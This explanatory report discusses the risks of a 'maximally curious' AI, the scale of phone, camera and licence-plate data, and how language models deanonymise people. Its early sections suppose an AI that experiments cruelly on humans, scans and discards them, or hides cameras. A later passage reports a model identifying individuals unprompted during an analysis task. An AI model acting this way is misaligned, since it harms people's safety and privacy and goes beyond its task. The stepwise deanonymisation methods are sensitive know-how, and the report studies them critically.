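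An AI's measure of interest might also be nothing like ours. Most people would rather know why the couple next door split up than how many leaves are on the couple's hedge, even if the hedge contains more information. Alexander imagines an AI that considers fingerprints the most complex thing about people and their food the least complex, so it grows a trillion fingers in vats and feeds everyone sludge. To prevent this, designers would have to specify which truths matter and by how much. People disagree about that as they do about morality, so Musk would have to decide whose curiosity to use, and he rejected programmed morality because it required the same kind of decision.

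Musk himself has described an intelligence that doesn't find people interesting. When Tablet asked him why aliens have not visited, he guessed that we might seem too primitive to be worth contacting. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), he compared the aliens to travellers who glance at an island of chimpanzees and sail on. A sufficiently advanced AI might ignore people in the same way.

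Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who designed some of the first artificially curious systems around 1990, argues that curious machines would be fascinated by life and by the civilisation that produced them. This is plausible, since an AI investigating why it has its goals would need to study the people who trained it. But Schmidhuber expects the fascination to last only until the machines understand us, after which they would be interested mainly in each other. In his theory, something is interesting only while the learner is still getting better at predicting it.

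### Watching, experimenting and storing

If an AI found people worth studying, it could watch them, experiment on them, or study a stored record of them. Watching takes few extra resources where sensors already exist and leaves people largely as they are, but they may never do the thing that would answer the AI's question.

Suppose an AI is watching a town under curfew and thinks it equally likely that the residents stay indoors because they agree with the curfew or because they fear the police. While the police patrol, both hypotheses predict equally empty streets, so the AI could watch for ten years without learning which is true. Suppose it then gets the patrols called off for a night, when each resident has a 90 per cent chance of staying in under the first hypothesis and a 10 per cent chance under the second. Observing one resident yields 0.53 bits of information, and observing three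 who decide independently yields 0.86 of the one bit needed to tell the hypotheses apart.

The AI would therefore have a reason to experiment, and its goal would give it no reason to prefer harmless experiments to cruel ones. Alexander writes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". The AI he imagines might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

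One reply is that experiments can spoil what they are meant to study. People behave differently when they know they are in an experiment, and there is only one human civilisation to study. An agent that plans ahead, as Orseau's does, would have reason not to destroy a source of information it still needed.

An AI's curiosity about people protects the species better than it protects individuals. A random sample of about 9,600 people is enough to estimate what share of a population has some trait to within one percentage point, 19 times out of 20. The required sample is almost the same size for a country of ten million as for the whole world. An AI interested in people in general could therefore lose most of them and still learn what it wanted to know. Only an AI curious about each individual would have a use for everyone, and it would also watch everyone most closely.

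A stored record containing only past observations would be useless to the ideal agent, because the agent would already have drawn every conclusion they support. Real machines can't do that, so they would have reason to keep everything and analyse it again later. A far more detailed record, such as a complete scan of someone's brain, might let the AI simulate that person and experiment on the simulation. Astral Codex Ten predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan all humans, vaporise the originals and carry on with simulations.

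Nobody knows how to make such a scan, or whether the simulation would behave like the person. The AI would need living people to check the simulation against, but each successful check would reduce what the AI could expect to learn from the next.

Yudkowsky and Soares object more generally that "happy, healthy, free humans are not a particularly efficient use of resources" for producing truths. Perhaps the best answer is that free people are an efficient source of truths about free people. A zoologist who wants to know how wolves hunt won't find out from wolves in a zoo. This gives the AI a reason to keep some people free for some time. But it would also want to know how people behave when they are hungry, imprisoned or afraid. And it would value a bit of information about a distant galaxy as highly as a bit about a free society.

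### When there is nothing left to learn

An agent that cares only about knowledge has no reason to protect a person except for what it might still learn by doing so. It will keep the person only while it expects to gain more information from them than it could by putting the resources they need to another use.

Each observation tends to lower *r*, but studying the person does not generally lower *c*. Once *r* reaches zero, any positive *c* is enough, and the AI would demolish the person's house, without needing any ill will, to get one more telescope reading.

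Alexander gives the example of human researchers, who have occasionally built colonies of very happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

Musk would reply that humanity keeps developing, so there will always be something new to see. But even if that is true of the species, it may give an AI little reason to spare a seventy-year-old with settled habits. Isaacson asked him whether staying rich in information was then a survival strategy for a civilisation, and in 虎嗅网's translation Musk agrees that one could infer this. People's safety would then depend on remaining interesting. An AI could also make them more interesting, for example by causing a famine, from which it might well learn more than from another ordinary harvest.

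### Interest without privacy

As long as the AI remained interested in people, it would have a reason to keep them alive and under observation, but not to give them privacy. Anything they did behind a closed door or said out of range of a microphone would be missing from its data. If people behaved differently because they knew about the cameras, the AI would learn more by hiding the cameras than by removing them. It might still leave people a good deal of choice, provided it could see what they chose, because someone choosing among many options reveals more than someone with only one.

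The chimpanzees in Musk's reserve are in much the same position, since they can move about inside it but have no say over the boundary or the observers. The comparison also gives curiosity too much credit, because people protect chimpanzees largely out of sympathy and concern for the species. In American laboratories, scientists seeking knowledge infected chimpanzees with hepatitis, and the National Institutes of Health stopped supporting biomedical research on them only in 2015.

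In the Tablet interview, Musk suggested that an AI could instead aim to maximise humanity's total freedom of action, according to a Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). Such an AI would still have a reason to leave people free after it had understood them, because their protection would no longer depend on its curiosity. However, the total could rise while some people lost their freedom.

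Alexander thinks understanding the universe is an admirable goal for an AI as long as it is not the whole safety plan. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would keep that goal but explain the world without acting in it. Alexander would rather start with an AI that follows orders, because its owner could tell it to be curious and, if it began dissecting people, tell it to stop. Everyone else's safety and privacy would then depend on the owner.

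## How much of daily life do connected devices and cameras record?

An AI looking for facts about people, whether for its own goal or on its owner's orders, can find only what some device has recorded. Nobody knows exactly how many such devices exist. IoT Analytics, a market-research firm, estimates that 21.1 billion Internet-of-Things devices were connected at the end of 2025, or about two and a half for every person alive. IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025) gives the same firm's forecast for 2030 as 39 billion. But *Operators must adapt their strategies to capture growing high-bandwidth IoT connectivity revenue* (Saunders, 2026) gives a 2025 total of just over 4 billion connections. Saunders writes about the revenue that network operators earn from connected devices, so she probably leaves out devices such as a light bulb on home Wi-Fi, which earns an operator nothing extra.

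Businesses account for 45 per cent of the connections IoT Analytics counts, and many of their devices monitor pumps, pallets and lifts rather than people. Such counts also usually leave out phones, which record more about their owners than almost any other device.

### Phones

A phone can find its position by timing signals from navigation satellites, which works best outdoors and sends nothing back to the satellites. It can also detect nearby Wi-Fi and Bluetooth transmitters and look up their known positions, which works indoors too. The mobile network must track which mast can reach the phone, so the operator can log that mast even when the owner has switched location services off. A mast may cover a few streets in a city or many kilometres of countryside, and operators often keep these logs for a year or more. According to Macdonald (2026), in *The Supreme Court just limited police access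 to your phone’s location trail*, phones combine all these signals and can sometimes locate themselves to within metres.

How often a phone records its position depends mostly on its apps. A navigation app does this about every second, while a weather app might need the position a few times a day. Macdonald names Instagram, Tinder and Candy Crush among the apps that can collect location data, and each company decides how long to keep the data, within legal limits. Apps can tag each position with an *advertising identifier*, a string of letters and digits that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps. iPhone apps need the owner's permission to read the identifier, and Android users can delete it.

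*San Diego's AI Battlefield Heats Up* (Abramsky, 2026) reports that Charles Lara, a San Diego police captain, defends the city's street cameras and plate readers as less invasive than the phones everyone carries. Lara has an obvious interest in the comparison, but he is right that people take phones into bedrooms and clinics where the police have no cameras.

### Street and shop cameras

A security camera typically records 15 to 30 pictures a second, day and night. When the recorder fills up, it writes over the oldest footage. The shop, landlord or police force that runs the camera usually holds the recording, and operators commonly keep footage for about a month. Singapore's police, for example, delete it after 31 days unless they need it for an investigation, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong police chief Raymond Siu backs government plan*.

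Estimates of the number of surveillance cameras in China vary more than threefold. Comparitech, a commercial website that reviews security products, gives about 1 billion cameras worldwide and 700 million in China, or almost one for every two Chinese people. Geographical cites a "conservative" 540 million for China. Security Sales & Integration's *Top 10 Countries and Cities by Number of Surveillance Cameras*, from about 2020, gives 14.4 cameras per 100 people there, or roughly 200 million in total.

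Even accounts of the same research disagree. SecurityInfoWatch's *Comparitech Report Highlights Rise in Global Surveillance, Spotlights U.S. Cities* (2025) puts the number of public cameras worldwide, including China, at 700 million and the global average at 5.82 cameras per 1,000 people. But 700 million cameras among 8.2 billion people would be about 85 per 1,000, so the average must leave most of them out.

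The figures for other countries are no more certain. Security Sales & Integration reports 15.3 cameras per 100 people in the United States, slightly more than in China, and 7.5 in the United Kingdom. A leaflet from the Hong Kong Police Force lists 7.3 million cameras in the UK in 2022, or about 11 per 100 people, and only 90,000 in Singapore in 2021. The British total almost certainly includes private cameras, while the Singaporean one covers those the police installed. Singapore's police plan to have 200,000 by 2030.

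Hong Kong's plan is better documented. The police programme, SmartView, began in 2024. A paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2026) reports about 5,000 cameras installed under the programme and about 6,000 connected from other departments and organisations. The government intends to add more than 20,000 a year and reach about 60,000 in 2028. That would be roughly 54 per square kilometre, about the density Macao already has. People often overstate the plan by describing it as facial recognition on 60,000 cameras by 2028.

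Hong Kong police switched on facial recognition on 16 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network*. A superintendent explains in The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* that the force lacks the computing power to run it on every camera. Officers instead use it to search past footage for a face or to set an alert for a missing or wanted person. Biometric Update's *Hong Kong to activate AI facial recognition across expanding SmartView network* reports that the police will keep video for up to 31 days but facial-recognition records, with images, times and places, for up to 180 days, so a record of where someone went can outlast the video by about five months.

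### Licence-plate readers

A licence-plate reader is a roadside camera that records each passing vehicle's plate, time and place in a searchable database. The largest American supplier is Flock Safety, founded in Atlanta in 2017. Its software also notes a vehicle's make, colour, body style and distinctive features, so officers can search for a car without knowing its full plate number. In a FlaglerLive article, the technology-policy scholar Jess Reia explains that the system can also compare plates with police lists and alert officers instantly. Police can look up a vehicle's registered owner from its plate. The City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?* tells residents that Flock does not collect a driver's identity, address or phone number, which may be true of what the camera records.

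In April 2026, Abramsky put Flock's network at 80,000 cameras in 6,000 communities. By August the company was claiming more than 120,000 in the same number of communities, according to Pew Research Center's *What We Know* (2026). Flock would have had to install over 300 cameras a day between those dates, so the lower figure was probably already out of date. Volunteers have mapped about 110,000 Flock plate readers, and a private researcher has listed as many as 175,000 cameras. DeFlock The USA's *Flock’s Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026) says the researcher's total includes devices that Flock never built, and that the same data show 123,638 cameras in service. DeFlock The USA is critical of Flock, yet its count is close to the company's, so the company's figure is probably about right.

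Flock also claims to record roughly 20 billion plate scans a month, according to Young Americans for Liberty, which campaigns against the cameras. That is about 5,500 scans per camera per day, which is plausible on a busy road. *Flock Safety operates one of the largest automated license plate surveillance networks*, a page of calculations on a personal website, divides the total among America's licensed drivers and gets 2.9 scans each per day. It estimates about nine for drivers in communities with Flock cameras. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the 31 per cent of communities with Flock have only 31 per cent of the drivers, but the cameras are mostly in cities.

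In August 2026 Flock cut its recommended retention period for licence plate data from 30 days to seven. It said that, of the searches officers make without a full plate number, more than 90 per cent happen within a week, according to Police1's *Flock sets 7-day default for ALPR data, adds mandatory misuse safeguards*. Existing customers may keep their old periods, and detectives will be able to save individual records for longer if an active case needs them. De Boer's *Only a Third of Flock's Surveillance Cameras Appear in Public Agency Records* reports that, among the 1,517 agencies that publish details of their use, the median agency has 12 cameras and keeps data for 30 days. The volunteers' map names an owner or operator for only 12 per cent of cameras, so it is often unclear who holds the records.

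Flock told Fortune (2026) that over half of its new revenue comes from products other than plate readers, including video cameras, gunshot detectors, drones and AI search software. DeFlock The USA counts 15,807 acoustic sensors in the network. Further growth is uncertain. By mid-August, more than 50 agencies or communities had cancelled, suspended or rejected a contract or switched off their cameras that year, according to a campaign group's count in The Spokesman-Review's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network*. In December Flock announced that it would cut 28 per cent of its staff, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *What to know about Flock Safety* (2026) reports.

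### Homes, cars and bodies

A video doorbell usually records a short clip when something moves in front of it, so it also records neighbours and passers-by. Amazon, which owns Ring, stores subscribers' clips for up to 180 days. Some other brands store clips on a memory card in the house. A smart speaker's microphone is always on, but the speaker normally sends sound to the company only after it detects its wake word or mistakes another sound for it. Amazon keeps recordings of requests to its Alexa assistant until the user deletes them, unless the user chooses a shorter period.

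Many new cars send their position, speed and braking to the manufacturer over a mobile connection. America's Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2025 that General Motors had collected some drivers' locations as often as every three seconds. Cars also have a crash recorder, which stores data in the vehicle from the last few seconds before an impact. Some cars film their surroundings while parked, including passers-by.

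Watches and fitness bands measure heart rate, movement and sleep. Some store a heart rate reading every five seconds and others every few minutes. The history usually stays in the owner's account until they delete it. Smart glasses take photographs and short videos when the wearer presses a button or gives a voice command. A small light shows that they are recording, but other people may not notice it or know what it means. The pictures go to the wearer's phone, and the manufacturer may also receive them if the wearer asks its AI assistant about what is in view.

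Smart electricity meters commonly take a reading every 15, 30 or 60 minutes, and the electricity company may keep the readings for a year or more. These readings show roughly when a household gets up, goes out and goes on holiday. Readings taken every few seconds can show which appliance somebody has turned on, but most companies do not collect readings that often.

Wi-Fi can reveal movement even if nobody in the room is carrying a device. Radio waves from a router bounce off walls, furniture and bodies, so when a person moves, the signals that reach a receiver change. Software can detect these changes many times a second, and in laboratory tests researchers have used them to tell people apart by how they walk. Some internet providers already sell motion alarms that work this way. Ordinary routers measure the signals to keep the connection working but do not normally store the measurements,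 so for now Wi-Fi could record people's movements but mostly does not.

### One day's records

Nora is an invented garden-centre worker who lives near Atlanta and drives 25 minutes each way to work. The table gives a rough count of the records devices make about her on an ordinary Tuesday. The intervals are realistic assumptions.

| Source | Assumption | Records | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
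| Car | A position every 3 seconds for 50 minutes | 1,000 | Carmaker |
| Phone apps | A position every 2 minutes | 720 | App companies |
| Watch | A heart rate every 5 minutes for 23 hours | 276 | Watch company |
| Mobile network | About 8 log entries an hour | 200 | Network operator |
| Smart meter | A reading every 15 minutes | 96 | Electricity company |
| Street and shop cameras | She passes 25 cameras | 25 | City, shops, employer |
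| Doorbells | Clips from her own and her neighbours' | 12 | Doorbell companies |
| Licence-plate readers | She drives past 6 | 6 | Police and other customers |
| Smart speaker | 6 requests | 6 | Speaker company |
| A colleague's smart glasses | 1 short video | 1 | The colleague |

The total is about 2,300 records, more than four-fifths of them positions, but it depends heavily on the recording intervals. If Nora's watch stored her heart rate every five seconds instead of every five minutes, the total would rise above 18,000, but nobody would know eight times as much about her. She spends eight hours asleep and eight at work, so two-thirds of her phone's positions show only two places. The smart meter's readings cover her whole household, so if she lives with someone else, they don't show which person ran the bath.

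Someone with all ten sets of records could reconstruct almost everywhere Nora went. They could not follow a conversation she had in the staff room or know why she drove home by a different road. Devices therefore already come close to pervasive observation of location for adults who carry a phone and live in a well-equipped city. They record much less of what people say, and anyone using the records can only guess what people think.

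### What stays unrecorded

Camera coverage is much sparser outside cities. About 80 per cent of the mapped Flock cameras are in urban areas, according to Pew Research Center. Georgia has 80 cameras per 100,000 residents, New Hampshire has one per 100,000, and volunteers have found only one camera in Alaska, though they may have missed some, especially where few volunteers live. Even in a town with plate readers, a median agency's 12 cameras would miss any journey that doesn't pass one of them. Most people also spend most of their time indoors, and Hong Kong's police say their cameras record only public areas.

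China may come closest to being an exception. A Beijing-based scholar said the urban and village camera networks together leave almost no geographic blind spots, according to Chinascope's summary of an April 2026 Radio Free Asia report. But a man from Shandong province complained in the same report that the cameras often fail to help with damaged vehicles, thefts or even missing children. Cameras are of limited use to residents if nobody checks the footage or the picture is too poor.

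CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) says facial recognition works best on clear, well-lit faces seen from the front, and less well on street footage, which often has odd angles, shadows, crowds and movement. CaraComp sells face-recognition software, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem. Number plates are easier to read than faces because they are flat and have standard lettering, which is one reason cars are easier to track than pedestrians.

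Other data never leaves the device. Macdonald reports that Google has moved much of its users' location history from its servers to their phones by default. That change could make it far harder for police to ask Google which phones were near a crime, the kind of request at issue in the Supreme Court's *Chatrie* ruling. A smart speaker also normally discards what it hears before the wake word. An observer would need access to the device, not just the company's servers, to get such data.

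Connected devices and cameras are unevenly spread. More than two billion people do not use the internet, and many of them live in places with few cameras. Geographical ranks Indore, in India, highest outside China for public cameras per person, with about 63 per 1,000 people, a sixth of its estimate for Chinese cities. Someone without a phone in a rich city is harder to follow than Nora, but still walks past cameras in other people's doorbells, parked cars and glasses. In a village with none of these devices, a person without a phone may leave no digital record of the day.

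## How does AI turn scattered records into knowledge of a person, and where does it fail?

Ten kinds of holder have Nora's 2,300 records for one Tuesday, and many of those records carry a code instead of her name. To learn about her, an observer has to join records from different sources that concern the same person (*linking*) and derive facts about her that no record states (*inference*). AI has made both much easier, and it can now link kinds of record that older software could hardly use. Predicting what a person will do next year has proved much harder.

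### Four points on a map

Suppose an app company sells a month of location records for 1.5 million phones, with a code in place of each owner's name. From Nora's posts and a neighbour, the buyer knows that she was in a certain café at noon on Saturday and at a petrol station at eight on Monday. The buyer lists every code that was near the café at that time and keeps those that were also near the petrol station on Monday at eight. If each fact fits one in a hundred of the remaining phones, the first leaves 15,000 candidates, the second 150 and a third one or two. After a fourth, the chance that any stranger still fits is about one in 70. (In the 33-bit example's terms, four such facts supply 26.6 bits, and singling out one phone among 1.5 million takes 20.5.) The remaining code is Nora's, and the buyer can now read the rest of her location records, including Thursday's visit to a clinic.

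Real movements behave in much this way. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) examined fifteen months of records on 1.5 million phone users and found that four points, each giving only the hour and the nearest mast, were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. By the study's formula, making the records ten times coarser lowers the share of people who can be singled out by only about a fifth.

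Critics objected that people are easier to single out among 1.5 million than in a larger population. One of them, El Emam, estimated that four points would single out only about 1 per cent of people in a dataset of some 20 million. His method assumed that anyone who was not unique matched exactly one other person. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, proved that this assumption always gives the lowest possible estimate. When they tested the method on their own records of a million people, it predicted that two points would single out 30 per cent of them, but the true share was about 70 per cent.

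Their estimate for 60 million people and four points is 93 per cent, but it comes from a statistical model they fitted to the smaller dataset. The minimum they could prove is 22 per cent, or 87 per cent with five points, and even that assumes people move independently of one another. The true figure for a whole country is therefore uncertain, but even 22 per cent is too high to call such records anonymous.

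A unique location trace stays anonymous until someone matches it to points, meaning places and times, where a known person was. New York's published taxi records listed no passengers, but *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* recounts that celebrities' rides could be tracked because paparazzi photographs often show a cab's number. Most people aren't followed by paparazzi, but they do post pictures and walk past cameras, and a system with face recognition on a few busy streets could collect four points on each of thousands of commuters within a week.

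### Linking what people write

Ordinary software handles location records well because they come in neat columns. It handles writing less well, so for a long time someone who posted under a false name was fairly safe unless a skilled investigator spent hours on them. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have weakened that protection. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built a four-step system to identify such people, described in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*.

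1. A language model reads an account's posts and summarises what they reveal, such as the writer's job, city, schools and hobbies.
2. Software turns each summary into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that similar summaries get similar numbers. It can then pick the 100 closest candidates out of many thousands almost at once.
3. A language model compares those candidates with the account and chooses one or none, and a stronger model checks the choice.
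4. The model rates its own confidence, and the attacker discards every match below a chosen level.

*Precision* and *recall* measure how well this works. Precision is the share of the system's claims that are right, and recall is the share of findable people that it finds. An attacker can usually raise one by giving up some of the other.

For the main test, the researchers took 987 profiles on LinkedIn, a professional networking site, whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts. The system then had to find the right account for each profile among about 89,000. It made about 445 correct matches and four or five wrong ones, a recall of 45.1 per cent at 99 per cent precision. An older method, adapted from the one that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov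 used to identify Netflix customers from their film ratings, had a recall of 0.1 per cent, or one person. Most of the gain came from the third step, without which recall fell to 4.4 per cent.

| Task | Candidates | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person behind a Hacker News account, using web search | Anyone on the web | 67% | 90% |
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | 89,000 | 45% | 99% |
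| Match a Reddit user's comments to others written at least a year later | 10,000 | About 33% | 99% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts in one film forum to posts in others | 9,781 | 3% | 99% |

The last row is so low because the system could use only opinions about films, and almost half of the users had mentioned just one film in both places. People become much easier to find as they write more. Among users who had mentioned ten or more films in both places, recall was 48 per cent, though at the easier level of 90 per cent precision.

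A larger pool of candidates protects pseudonymous users less than one might hope. On the LinkedIn task, recall at 90 per cent precision fell from 68 per cent with 1,000 candidates to 55 per cent with 89,000. If that trend continued, recall would be about 27 per cent with 100 million candidates, but that is about a thousand times the largest number tested. The tests also overstate how well the system would work on most pseudonymous accounts. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn profile is not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say that such profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, even after editing.

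### From invented interviews to real ones

A newer study shows the size of this bias. The AI company Anthropic had published 1,250 interviews with working people about their use of AI, with names removed. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) ran language models with web search on all of them, and repeated runs consistently identified 43 people, or 3.4 per cent. Nobody outside Anthropic can check these identifications against the real names, so some may be wrong.

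To get a test with known answers, the researchers also had a model write 822 imitation interviews, each based on a real person who had taken part in Reddit's question-and-answer sessions. The five best set-ups named the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of these. For six of the stronger set-ups, 89 to 97 per cent of the answers marked highly confident were correct, so an attacker could ignore the rest.

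The gap between 3 per cent and 48 per cent probably comes mostly from who the people were. The imitation interviews concern journalists, film-makers, company founders and others who had sought publicity. Even within that group, the models confidently found 51 per cent of the professors, on average, and 6 per cent of the actors. A professor's university, field and publications together fit one person, whereas an actor shares each film with a large cast. A garden-centre worker with no web page should be harder to find than either, at least for a system that can search only the public web. Her advantage would shrink if the system could also search a data broker's files or police number-plate records.

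Removing more from the text helps only partly. Wen and Li used standard software to mask names, places and organisations in 143 of the interviews that at least one model had solved, and at least one model still solved 85 per cent of them. The clue is often an ordinary phrase about a job, a project and a span of years. Replacing true details with false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75 to 34 per cent, though several models detected the contradictions and attributed them to transcription errors. Even without web search, three models named 15 to 28 per cent of the 822 people from what they had learned in training.

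When these systems fail, they may harm a stranger. In cases where the right name had come up in a search but the model still answered wrongly, it named another specific person 82 per cent of the time.

An AI may also link records without being asked. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave language models pairs of datasets, one with names and one without, and an ordinary analysis task. Claude 4.5 identified the right individual in 16 of 20 cases while doing the task. The researchers also gave a model 40 search histories from the logs that the internet company AOL released in 2006, selecting histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. The model named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public sources. Once a name is attached, years of searches about illness, debt or divorce can be linked to that person.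 A knowledge-maximising AI would have a reason to do this routinely, because it can learn more from a record when it knows which other records belong to the same person.

### Facts that no record states

Language models can infer personal details that people never state. If someone writes "our clocks didn't change, so I was an hour late for the Denver call", Arizona is a good guess for where they live, because Denver moves its clocks forward in March and most of Arizona does not. A later complaint about scorpions strengthens that guess. Models are good at this because their training text covers time zones, scorpions and almost everything else that people mention in passing. Lermen and colleagues report that an earlier system, AutoProfiler, extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85 to 92 per cent accuracy.

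Errors add up across a profile, so a set of mostly accurate inferences can still fall short of knowing someone. If a system infers ten facts about each person, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, only about 35 per cent of the profiles will be entirely correct, and the system may be unable to identify them.

Photographs reveal facts in similar ways. A picture file can contain the coordinates of where it was taken, although many social networks remove them. Without coordinates, a model can estimate the location from the language on a shop sign, the side of the road cars drive on, the shape of a plug socket or the kind of trees. These clues usually narrow the location to a country or region, and a distinctive building can narrow it to a street. Uniforms, wedding rings and medicine packets can suggest a person's job, marital status or health. But the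 system can identify someone from their face only if it has another picture of that face with a name attached.

Movement may reveal the most, because few people can fake it for long. A phone's usual location at night is probably its owner's home, and its usual location on weekdays is probably their workplace. Farzanehfar and colleagues list studies that used location data to predict income, age, sex, personality, sleeping hours and friendships. Two phones that are often in the same place in the evening probably belong either to friends or to strangers in neighbouring flats.

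Someone with a phone's log of nearby Wi-Fi routers can work out where the phone has been without any location records. *Tracking Human Mobility Using WiFi Signals*, a study of students, found that a typical phone had detected some 22,000 routers, but knowing the positions of about 20 per person was enough to show where that person was 90 per cent of the time.

Müller goes further and says that Google knows things about him that he does not, since its data might show him to be more right-wing than he would like to admit. That may be true, but this sort of inference is the hardest to check, because if it contradicts his own account of his politics, it is not obvious which is wrong. More practically, he argues that a company cannot promise that its records are harmless, because it cannot know what later analysis will find in them.

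### The cost of watching

A good detective would also notice the clues in these studies. Lermen and colleagues argue that language models matter mainly because they make the work cheaper. Their web-searching system cost $1 to $4 per account, so trying a million accounts would cost $1 million to $4 million. Human investigators spending three hours on each account at $40 an hour would cost $120 million, and the job would occupy 1,500 people for a year.

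Labour has always limited surveillance. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and well over 100,000 informants, but it could watch only some people closely. Following one suspect covertly takes a team, and five officers at $50 an hour cost $6,000 over 24 hours. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems already in use, from Flock's licence-plate readers to a police data platform in China, and attributes to AI "a dramatic reduction in the cost and labor required to sustain surveillance at scale".

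Replacing video with text descriptions can greatly reduce the storage needed. A camera that records at two megabits a second produces 21.6 gigabytes a day. A billion cameras, Comparitech's count for the world, would produce 21.6 exabytes a day, enough to fill 720,000 hard drives of 30 terabytes each. Suppose instead that software watches the video and keeps only a short description every minute, such as "Woman in red coat walks north with grey dog. White van parked outside bakery. Two boys on bicycles." That description takes 99 bytes. At 100 bytes a minute, each camera would produce 144 kilobytes a day, and a billion cameras would produce 144 terabytes, which fits on five of the same drives.

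Writing the descriptions would cost much more than storing them, which is almost free. A billion cameras would need 1.44 trillion descriptions a day. At a guessed price of a hundredth of a cent each, that would cost $144 million a day. Hong Kong's police have the same problem on a smaller scale, as they lack the computing power to run face recognition on every camera.

A city with 5,000 cameras, though, would pay $720 a day. Human watchers would get bored and cost far more. If each watched 20 screens, the city would need 250 on duty at any time and about 1,050 on the payroll to cover nights and weekends. At $40,000 a year each, they would cost $115,000 a day.

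If software describes the scene once a minute, someone who crosses the picture in ten seconds has only about a one-in-six chance of being in view when it does. Describing the scene every ten seconds would fix most of that and multiply the computing bill by six, but the descriptions would still leave out details. If a description omits a woman's limp, nobody can search for it later unless the video still exists.

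A newer kind of search partly avoids this problem. Software can turn pictures into embeddings, as Lermen's system does with summaries of people's posts, and can place a picture close to the words that describe it. An officer types "man carrying a ladder near a white van", and the system returns the moments whose embeddings are closest to that of the sentence. With older video software, engineers had to decide in advance what it should detect, such as a red car or a person crossing a line. Officers can now search old footage for things nobody had thought to look for when it was recorded.

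The system will return its nearest matches even if no man with a ladder walked past, so someone still has to check the results. But that person looks at 20 clips instead of footage from 5,000 cameras, so the number of human watchers no longer limits how much a city can search.

### A hundred targets among ten million people

Finding a man with a ladder is easier than finding people who are planning a crime. Such people are rare, so most alarms can be false even when the software is accurate. Suppose software scans ten million people, 100 of whom are planning an attack. If it detects 99 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, it will flag 99 attackers and 99,999 innocent people, so only about one alarm in 1,000 will be right.

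If checking an alarm takes an hour, checking them all would take 50 people a full year, and human watchers would be the bottleneck again. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 100,000 for even half the alarms to be right.

A second test with the same accuracy would cut the list to 98 attackers and 1,000 innocent people, and a third would cut it to 97 attackers and ten innocent people. This works only if the tests make unrelated mistakes, which is rarely true of tests that use records about the same person's life. Nora orders fertiliser for the garden centre, so software that checks purchases and software that checks deliveries may both flag her.

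The same software works far better when investigators already have grounds for suspicion. If they start with 1,000 people of whom 50 are attackers, it flags about 50 attackers and ten others. Mass scanning fails here because attackers are rare, which better cameras cannot change. It may still suit a government willing to detain 100,000 innocent people to catch 99 guilty ones. The false alarms would not be a reason for a knowledge-maximising AI to stop scanning either. An alarm is useless as proof, but it still provides information by raising the probability that someone is an attacker from one in 100,000 to about one in 1,000.

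Rarity also casts doubt on one of the more alarming claims about linking. Every profile in the LinkedIn test had a match to find, but most people whom an attacker looks for may have none. From their tests on Reddit users, Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the system could find about 9 per cent of the true matches, with 90 per cent of its claimed matches correct. That would require it to wrongly match no more than about one in a million of the accounts that have no match. They tested some 5,000 such accounts, so their estimate depends on the system having made no mistakes among them. But a system that wrongly matched six in 10,000 would still have about a one in 20 chance of making no mistakes in 5,000. If only one account in 10,000 had a match, fewer than two in 100 of that system's claimed matches would be right. The researchers say that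 these estimates vary a great deal when matches are so rare.

### Where someone is and what they will do

Location is among the easiest things to predict about people. *Measuring Large-Scale Social Networks with High Resolution* describes a study of 50,000 phone users that put the limit of predictability at 93 per cent, so even a perfect method would be wrong at least 7 per cent of the time. The limit is high because people spend most of their lives in a few places. Anyone can predict that Nora will be at home at three in the morning. The day she drives home by another road falls within the unpredictable remainder, although an observer would most like to foresee days like that.

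Predicting how a life will turn out is harder. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. Researchers had followed 4,242 American families since the birth of a child around 2000 and had collected thousands of facts about each. 160 teams used the data from birth to age nine to predict six outcomes at age 15. A score of 1 meant perfect prediction, and 0 meant doing no better than guessing the average for everyone. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the best scores as 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a lay-off. A score of 0.19 means the typical error was only about 10 per cent smaller than guessing the average would give.

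The results would have looked far more impressive as percentages of correct answers. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, eviction, another of the six outcomes, happened to 6 per cent of the families in the data the teams used. A program that predicted no evictions would therefore have been right about 94 per cent of the time without using any information about the families.

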